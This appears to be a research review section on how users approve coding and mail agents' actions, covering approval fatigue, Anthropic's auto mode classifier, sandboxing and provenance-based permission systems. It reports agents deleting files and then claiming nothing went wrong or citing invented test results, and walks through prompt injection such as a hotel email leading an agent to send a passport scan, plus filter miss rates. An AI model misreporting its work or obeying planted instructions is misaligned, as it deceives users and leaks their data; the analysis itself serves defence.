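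Browser warnings are also more trustworthy than an agent's explanations. The browser writes the warning and the dangerous website cannot change the wording, whereas an injected instruction can influence an agent's explanation. Reading browser warnings more carefully generally makes users safer, but reading a hijacked agent's explanation more carefully may only make them believe it more.

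## Approval records, failure reports and interviews from deployed agents

Coding agents can ask for approval dozens of times during one task, and the companies that run them can record every answer. Most of the published figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In March 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and every shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). A shell command is a line of text that tells the computer to run a program, and it can do anything from listing files to deleting them. On 14 August, Anthropic began making an automated check the default instead for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The approval rates below come from users who still answered the prompts themselves.

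### How often users approve

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which gives no sample, period or definition for the figure. It says that constant clicking leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic published a newer figure of 97%, again without a sample or period. The rise may be because users became less careful, the agent made fewer bad requests, or Anthropic counted differently.

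Both rates leave out actions that users have allowed to run without a prompt. Explanations shown in approval prompts don't reach users for these actions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. Permission prompts are turned off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions.

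In February 2026, Anthropic published research on how the share of sessions run without any manual approval changes as users gain experience. The sample was all interactive use by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, according to the text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The share was about 20% for new users, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. jc-aiwiki's summary of the research, *Measuring agent autonomy*, defines new users as those with fewer than 50 sessions and puts the share at over 40% among people with 750 or more.

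Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time had averaged at least four or five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start, so the rise does not necessarily mean that individual users changed. Anthropic describes the rise as trust building gradually, but also notes that manual approval was the default at the time, so some people may simply have taken a while to change the setting.

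Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, up from 5% to about 9% according to jc-aiwiki. Anthropic's summary, reposted in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, says that people stop reviewing each action and step in when needed. This does not look like fatigue, since tired users would be expected to interrupt less. But stepping in works best when the work is slow or reversible. If an agent emailed a user's passport scan, the email would probably be sent before she noticed.

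### Why 930 approvals say little about one attack

Suppose that a user sees 1,000 prompts, one of which comes from a planted instruction, and approves 930. Her approval rate is

A = (1 − q) × h + q × u

Here q is the share of prompts that are injected, h is the share of harmless prompts she approves, and u is her unsafe approval rate. With q = 0.001, the last term can add at most 0.1 percentage points, or one approval in 1,000. The rate therefore depends almost entirely on how she treats harmless requests. Two very different users could produce the same record:

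| | Harmless prompts approved | Harmless prompts denied | Injected prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt | 930 | 69 | Denied |
| Clicks without reading | 929 | 70 | Approved |

The careful user might deny the attack, along with 69 harmless requests because she prefers another approach. The other user might deny 70 requests at random, which would give her a 7% chance of stopping the attack. A company that saw only that each user had approved 930 requests could not tell which one was careful. The 93% approval rate is not suspiciously high either, since people in the ledger study approved between 86% and 92% of harmless requests even though they knew their job was to judge them.

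Anthropic argues that a 97% approval rate is high enough to suggest reflexive clicking. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which shows that they do not accept everything the agent puts in front of them. However, a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a single command, and rejecting one may be the ordinary way to ask for changes, so people could read both with equal care and still reject far more plans.

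Response times would be better evidence of whether users read the prompts. At 280 words a minute, a prompt of 28 words takes six seconds to read, so a user who approves it after one second has not read it all. She might still recognise a routine command at a glance, so response times would be most informative for commands she had not seen before. Anthropic gives no response times with either of its approval rates.

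Researchers could measure the unsafe approval rate directly by planting test requests that they know the user should deny. If they showed the test request early to some people and late to others, they could also measure whether detection falls as prompts accumulate.

### A dangerous command in 1,053 test sessions

Anthropic reported such a test in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

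The testers caught the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Considering sampling error alone, the true rate would be between about 12% and 16%. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is the most direct published evidence that people become less watchful as an agent keeps asking for approval. If the testers denied harmless prompts about as often as Claude Code's users do (3%), the later figure is little better than chance. But the early figure matters more, because people who had seen few prompts already missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Even if fatigue caused all of the later decline, it would account for a small part of the failures.

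The rarity of dangerous requests may explain more. In the ledger study, half the requests were harmful, and people approved between 24% and 55% of those. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command among ordinary ones, and 86% approved it. The tasks differed too much for an exact comparison, but the approval rate was higher where dangerous requests were rarer, as the prevalence effect predicts.

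Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the command or how many testers had seen 50 prompts by then. People who click quickly may get through more prompts, so the late group may have been less careful from the start. Even a real decline could reflect habituation or growing trust instead of fatigue.

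The testers worked in a special environment with none of their own code at risk, which probably made them less careful than a developer at work. Knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to support replacing most manual approval with an automated check. The danger was visible in the command, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to an injected action that looks ordinary. It also doesn't show whether an accurate explanation would have helped.

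### What 290 failure reports can show

Public complaints show some of what happens when approval fails outside a test. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. GitHub issues, where users report faults to developers, supplied 205 of them, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. Confirmed harm occurred in 158 cases. Another 49 reports demonstrated an attack route, and 83 described a weakness not shown to cause damage. The researchers defined their categories on 100 reports, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels by hand.

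User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions go ahead without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt did not make the effect of the command clear. Some reports involved both. The model's own errors contributed to 168 reports, 21 of which involved planted instructions, and failures in the surrounding software contributed to 218.

In one example of an unclear prompt, a user had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a long line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement, and searched the file for the old and new words. One of the buttons approved the command and told Codex not to ask again about that type of edit. A user who clicked it to avoid deciphering another such line would also have given up the chance to review later edits of that type.

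Reports like these show that a failure can happen and often how, but not how common it is, because people rarely post about sessions that went well. The 80 cases of automatic approval make up 28% of the reports. In Anthropic's data, between 20% and somewhat over 40% of sessions ran without any manual approval. These figures do not show that automatic approval makes damage more likely, though the comparison is crude because the reports cover 13 products and many may not mention the settings.

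The reports probably underrepresent silent attacks, because a user who doesn't know that her agent forwarded her passport scan can't report it. Where the reports made clear whether the user had noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% never did. Security researchers reported the cases that users never noticed, which typically involved the theft of passwords or keys. The 21 cases of planted instructions are therefore weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed, especially since some were researchers' demonstrations.

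The reports also describe how agents account for their own failures. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it made false claims, such as citing test results it had invented. One agent erased a file and immediately declared that no problems had occurred. These percentages probably exaggerate the problem, because people may be quicker to complain about an agent that denies the damage. Still, many of the users who most needed an explanation got no help from the agent's account.

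### Why developers click through

Click records do not include reasons, so two research groups asked developers for theirs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All regularly used coding agents, and 12 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer.

These developers put most of their effort into preparing the task and checking the finished code. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never sought out its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. If so, the cause was not fatigue, because their attention to the reasoning had not declined. One developer said that criticising every step would be impractical if he wanted to move fast, so he had the agent follow a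 detailed specification.

To save effort when reviewing, the developers relied on shortcuts:

- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and explanations for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

Relying on the plan is especially risky when the agent might read planted instructions. In the mail example, the agent could draw up a harmless plan to read and summarise four messages, then open the hotel's message and send the passport. The plan would accurately describe what the agent intended before the attack.

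Those interviews covered oversight in general and took place more than a year ago, when agents were less capable. Salerno and colleagues looked more closely at permission prompts in 18 interviews, held between June and August 2026 and published in October. They then gave survey respondents a list of statements based on the interviews, from which they could choose more than one. Of the 115 respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

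| Statement about the respondent | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Reads permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Approves them by default | 20.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Sometimes shortens or skips review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information | 42.1% |

A third of respondents reported becoming less careful, which an approval rate alone cannot show. The interviews suggest several causes. One developer said he was concerned about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring". That could be habituation, or a sensible conclusion that those requests were safe. Another often approved requests without much thought because he was rushing. A third developer complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to work faster. The last two had reasons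 to hurry that would have existed even on their first prompt.

The developer who described tiredness most clearly said that reading the agent's requests and then deciding on them was exhausting, yet she kept doing it. Fewer prompts might help all four developers, but for different reasons, and the one with a deadline might still skip those that remained.

Respondents also said that how carefully they checked depended on the request. About 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected ones. Two-thirds were less likely to approve something that did not fit the task, which is the check that would catch the passport email. Yet 98% were more willing to grant read-only access, which cannot damage a file but is how a planted instruction reaches the agent.

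All of this is self-reported, and people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, while only about one in seven of Anthropic's testers stopped a plainly dangerous command. The two groups were different, and people can read a command without understanding it, but the gap is large. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so their sample may include unusually many people with strong views on permissions.

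### What products show their users

Approval prompts are common across the industry. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026, using public documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and incident reports. Two researchers independently classified a random fifth of the material, which also included academic papers, and agreed on a scheme. One then classified the rest, and the other spot-checked the work.

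| What the user can do | Products |
|---|---|
| Set limits, such as which folders the agent may use | 16 |
| Approve or deny individual actions as the agent works | 15 |
| Write rules for the agent's behaviour | 14 |
| See or set trust labels on data | 0 |

Public documents may omit some features, and the products have changed since. Wang and colleagues also found no product that used a language model to check actions against the user's request, and concluded that no deployed system relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Anthropic had released a preview of such a check in March, so the first finding was already doubtful.

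The survey records whether a product asks for approval, but not whether the prompt explains the action. The Codex prompt described above showed the proposed command but not its source. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* is mostly about how users control what the agent does. Users of the Claude apps can set each type of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so they can let the agent read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation. Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to edit and approve before work begins. A plan gives some idea of why a later action might be needed, but it cannot name a source that the agent has not yet read.

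In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of developers asked for lasting logs of the agent's activity and 45.8% for a clearer view of what it had accessed. One interviewee imagined a map of the file system showing where the agent had been, which would amount to a simple provenance record. But many of the same respondents admitted to skipping the reasoning the agent already showed them, so Salerno and colleagues recommend making the important parts easier to find instead of showing more.

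When Claude Code fetches a web page or opens a file, separate software scans the content for planted instructions and adds a warning to the agent's context if it finds something suspicious. Anthropic's descriptions of this feature do not mention also notifying the user. If a mail assistant worked the same way and the scan recognised the hotel's line about the passport, the agent would receive the warning, and the user would learn of the attempt only if the agent told her.

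## Trials of ways to ask less often and show less

When an agent asks about every action, most of its user's attention goes to harmless requests. Designers can reduce the user's effort by removing or shortening prompts, but either change could let more attacks through. A useful trial therefore measures both the effort saved and the harmful actions that go ahead, but few trials have measured both.

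### Sandboxing

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent's commands can reach. Commands inside it can do little damage elsewhere, so the software can run them without asking the user. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced sandboxing for Claude Code. Sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, according to Anthropic's *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), a Japanese machine translation of that post.

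That figure measures interruptions, not attacks. A sandbox works even if nobody reads anything. If the user's documents folder lies outside it, the planted line in the hotel's message cannot make the agent open the passport scan. But a mail assistant that is allowed to read the folder and send mail could leak the scan without leaving its sandbox. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability has to be configured. In a later post on containment, Anthropic writes that this is also where many of its most surprising security failures have occurred.

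### Auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode, now the default on several plans, sends each tool call to a classifier. Anthropic says the classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. According to the newsletter *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, the user gets a manual prompt after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

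According to the newsletter, the classifier's input also excludes the results of tool calls, so that text in a file or web page cannot mislead it directly. In the mail example, it could detect that a request for a summary does not require sending a passport scan, but it could not identify for the user the hotel's message as what prompted the email, because its input would not include that message.

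The error rates below come from gu-log (2026), a site that summarised Anthropic's evaluation. The classifier works in stages. An overeager action is one where the agent went beyond what the user wanted.

| Test | First stage alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, among 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, among 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed, among 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

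The full system makes far fewer false alarms than the first stage but misses about three times as many harmful actions. It missed nine of 52 (17%), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Even 30% would be well below the 86% of plainly dangerous commands that Anthropic's human testers missed, although the two tests used different actions.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at one customer who has started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December. His team found that about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a denial, which the post cites as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". The figure doesn't establish this, because mistaken denials alone could produce it. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, a session of 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one denial (1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10).

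### Predicting the user's answer

Software could also learn from the user's earlier decisions and answer some prompts for her. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 200 people whether an imaginary assistant should share particular data with particular tools. For each request, participants could choose to share always, share this time, refuse this time or refuse always.

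The researchers then built a predictor with two parts. A language model reads a person's earlier answers and some background information. The other part looks for people with similar answers and passes its most confident recommendations to the language model. The researchers tested the predictor on 7,563 "always" and "never" decisions from 181 people.

It predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly, but it would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused. Its most confident predictions were 94.4% accurate, but they covered only 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to answer about three-quarters of them.

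The predictor helps new users little. With no earlier answers from a user, it was 66.9% accurate, while a program that always shared would have scored 69.3%, because people allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests. With answers to one to four queries, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

Leaving out the "this time" answers probably made the task easier, because those were the cases people wanted to decide again. Participants disagreed most about some of the most sensitive data. They withheld passport information 54.0% of the time even when a task needed it, so other people's choices would poorly predict whether a particular user would share hers.

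A prediction that matches what the user would choose can also be unsafe. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. A predictor trained on those answers would repeat the mistake without giving the user another chance to notice it. If she had once let a travel tool use her passport, the predictor might also approve the hotel's request. Wu and colleagues included requests for unnecessary data but did not test the predictor against planted instructions.

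### Counting the approvals that provenance records save

Kolluri and colleagues, from Microsoft, EPFL and TU Wien, define autonomy as the share of consequential actions an agent can take without human approval while security is preserved. They measure it by running the agent on harmless tasks and counting the calls that it would have to refer to a person. If v(τᵢ) is that count for the agent's run on task i, their two metrics are

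human-in-the-loop load = sum of v(τᵢ) over the completed tasks

TCR@k = share of all tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes without asking for approval, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes when approvals are unlimited.

An ordinary agent has to ask the user before every consequential call because it cannot reliably tell which calls an outsider could have influenced. With provenance labels, software can skip the approval prompt for any call that satisfies the trusted-action or permitted-flow policy described earlier. The results below are averages of five runs on AgentDojo with GPT-5.

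| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed without approval | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| The same agent with provenance labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES, which hides untrusted text from the planner | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia, which also plans around the policies | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

The first two rows differ only in the labels, which removed about a fifth of the approvals without changing how many tasks the agent completed. Prudentia, the researchers' own agent, also tells the model which policies apply to each tool. Before opening untrusted text, the model has to write down why it needs the text and which calls will follow. If none of those calls is consequential, it opens the text without asking the user. Otherwise, it can ask the user to endorse the text.

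In one run, a user wanted her appointments for a day and a password-reset link from an email. Prudentia opened the calendar entries and the email without asking her, since it only had to report their contents. She saw no prompts, but the link she received came from untrusted text, which the policies on tool calls do not check.

Prudentia's advantage depends on the model. With GPT-4o, it completed 61.4% of tasks with 23.8 approvals, while the ordinary agent with labels completed 72.2% with 39.4 approvals. FIDES needed 7.8 approvals but completed 56.3% of tasks. Only approvals in completed tasks are counted, so an agent can lower its count by failing more often. With GPT-4o, Prudentia cost about four to six cents per task, compared with roughly one cent or less for the labels alone.

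No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a reviewer approves every harmless call that needs approval and stops every injected one, so the metrics measure how often an agent needs a person, not how well that person decides.

### Eighteen actions under three kinds of control

Yan's experiment of August 2026, described earlier, did measure people's decisions. Besides the people who judged every action and those who set rules in advance, it included a group of 44 people for whom a language model screened the agent's actions first. The model allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task, to the participant.

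| | Judged every action | Model screened first | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Actions beyond the task that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

The screening cleared only actions that the task required, which raised the share of unrequested actions among the prompts from 39% to 70%. People spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds instead of eight. Yet they approved slightly more of the unrequested actions than people who saw everything, though chance could explain the difference. A good filter can therefore save effort without improving the remaining decisions.

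After adjustment, people who set their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of these actions than those who judged every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Whether they saved time is uncertain, because the interval for that difference includes zero. Their rules also left most decisions for later. In the private-data category, "never" would have blocked two unrequested actions and nothing the task required, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask". They could not know in advance that "never" wouldn't block anything they needed.

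Before the simulated day began, participants in this group said the assistant should never take certain kinds of action on its own. When such actions later appeared in prompts, they approved 24 of 56. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, but an attacker would also benefit from their willingness to do so.

Yan suggests that a system could turn repeated approvals into narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones. In the mail example, if the attacker controlled the friend's mailbox, such a rule would let the agent send the passport there unless it also limited what the agent could attach.

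### Permissions with boundaries

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a system that sets such limits. ConLeash, published in May, describes every tool call by where its input comes from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what effect the call has. Together these form a boundary, φ. A call goes ahead without a prompt if

φ ⊑ φ′

for some boundary φ′ that the user has already approved, meaning that the call stays within φ′ on all four counts. Suppose she allows searches in a project's sales folder. The agent can then search that folder again freely, but a search of her whole home directory brings up a new prompt. She can also write rules that no later approval overrides, such as never sending a particular file to anyone.

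Sixteen people tried ConLeash and a conventional prompt with "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". They did three tasks with each, using recorded agent actions. Four of the six tasks included an escalation. In one, the agent emailed a project update to a company's staff as requested, then sent confidential revenue figures to two outsiders.

With ConLeash, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% with the conventional prompt. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of calls automatically because they fell within an earlier permission. Participants rated it less disruptive, and 15 of the 16 preferred it. One of the researchers moderated each session over video, which may have led participants to judge the new design more favorably.

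Li and colleagues argue that boundaries make people safer because a call that exceeds them triggers a new prompt. That prompt only helps if the user refuses the call. The paper does not report how often people approved these escalations, and 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. The study therefore provides evidence about effort but not about harmful approvals.

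The rules written in advance are more promising, because they block an action without asking the user. Participants wrote 48 such rules for three tasks with a live agent, and ConLeash enforced 45 correctly. The other three failed because their wording was vague, as in "don't touch my photos". A rule against sending passport scans would stop the hotel's request, but only if the user had thought to write it beforehand.

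The researchers also replayed 50 work sessions from six developers, with 1,435 tool calls. ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 calls that crossed a boundary, while auto mode stopped six. The researchers used ConLeash's own definition of a crossing, so this does not make auto mode a worse defence. Many crossings were ordinary file operations in a different folder, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that auto mode looks for danger rather than boundary crossings. ConLeash would have interrupted the developers on at least 19% of calls, and a language model took 4.7 seconds to classify each call.

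### When a full explanation repays its cost

The experiment on the Cumulative Consent Ledger measured harmful approvals, harmless refusals and time together, so its results can show roughly what a longer explanation is worth. Compared with the short description, the ledger added 16.9 seconds to the median decision. It lowered approvals of harmful requests by 30.8 percentage points and approvals of harmless ones by 5.8 points. The extra reading time for each additional injection stopped is then

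extra time = Δt / (q × Δu)

Here Δt is the added time per request, q is the share of requests that are injected, and Δu is the reduction in the unsafe approval rate. If one request in 1,000 is injected, the user spends an extra 16.9 / (0.001 × 0.308) ≈ 55,000 seconds, or about 15 hours, for each unsafe approval prevented. The user would also refuse about 58 more harmless requests in every 1,000.

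| Share of requests injected | Requests read per extra injection stopped | Extra reading time | Extra harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,240 | 15 hours | 189 |
| 1 in 20 | About 65 | 18 minutes | 4 |

At one in 1,000, the ledger is worth reading only if a successful attack would be worse for the user than losing 15 hours and having to redo 189 refused requests. That could be true of a large bank transfer, but not of most emails. At one in 20, the ledger would be worth reading to prevent almost any serious harm.

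These figures are illustrative. They use median times instead of means, and a few very slow decisions could make the true average higher. The approval rates come from a 20-minute study in which half the requests were harmful. If people become less careful when attacks are rare, the longer screen would prevent fewer attacks and take more time for each one prevented.

### The attacks a filter misses

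Software can approve harmless requests automatically, so that injections make up a larger share of the requests the user sees. But such a filter also approves some attacks, and explanations can't help the user catch attacks she isn't shown.

Suppose an agent makes 100,000 requests, of which 100 are injected. An invented filter flags 83 of the injections, the rate auto mode achieved on overeager actions, and 1.6% of the harmless requests. About one flagged request in 20 is then an attack. If people decide as they did in the ledger study, four designs would give these results:

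| Design | Injections carried out | Harmless requests refused | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt for every request | 55 | 8,300 | 450 hours |
| Ledger for every request | 24 | 14,200 | 920 hours |
| Filter, then ledger for flagged requests | 37 | 230 | 16 hours |
| Filter blocks flagged requests | 17 | 1,600 | None |

The objection is correct but incomplete. With the filter and the ledger together, 37 attacks succeed, 13 more than if the user had read the ledger for every request. But that reading would take 920 hours, and no one would stay equally careful throughout. If users were prompted for every request and missed attacks as often as Anthropic's testers did, 86 of the 100 attacks would succeed.

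In the last two rows, asking the user about flagged requests lets through 20 attacks that the filter alone would have stopped, but it also saves about 1,370 harmless requests from being blocked. With a filter this accurate, her review mainly protects useful work, and blocking outright would be safer for actions she could easily redo herself.

An attacker who studies the filter could get more than 17 attacks past it, as the adaptive attacks on other defences showed. The design still needs limits on requests the filter clears, such as a sandbox or a rule against sending certain files. It also needs a record that the user can check afterwards, because the approval screen won't show her the attacks the filter missed.

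### A short cause with details on demand

Another way to save the user time is to show one line about the cause of an action and link to the full history. For the passport email, the card could show "Requested in a message from an outside sender" and quote the hotel's sentence.

Suppose the line took four seconds to read, about a quarter of the time the ledger added. By the same formula, it would stop more attacks per hour of reading than the ledger if it kept more than a quarter of the ledger's benefit, or about 7.3 percentage points. That seems plausible when one sentence is enough to reveal the attack. It is less likely when the harm builds up over several steps, as in the invoice case, because a user might need to see both her original restriction and the file's history.

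The line also has to be enough on its own because, judging by the browser data, few users would open the details. None of the agent trials described here compared a short statement of the cause with a full explanation, so the four-second figure and the benefit are both guesses.

### How long the trials lasted

Auto mode has the longest record of use, with months of work at one customer. The customer's published figures cover sessions and denials, but not attacks that got through. Anthropic's figure for sandboxing also comes from real use, but it measures only the number of prompts.

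The experiments that observed people's decisions were much shorter. Participants spent about 18 minutes on Wu and colleagues' questions, an average of 11 minutes on Yan's study, and an hour on ConLeash. The developers whose sessions Li and colleagues replayed had not used ConLeash while they worked, so those sessions cannot show whether they would have kept reading its prompts. None of these trials followed the same users for weeks while measuring how many harmful actions they approved.
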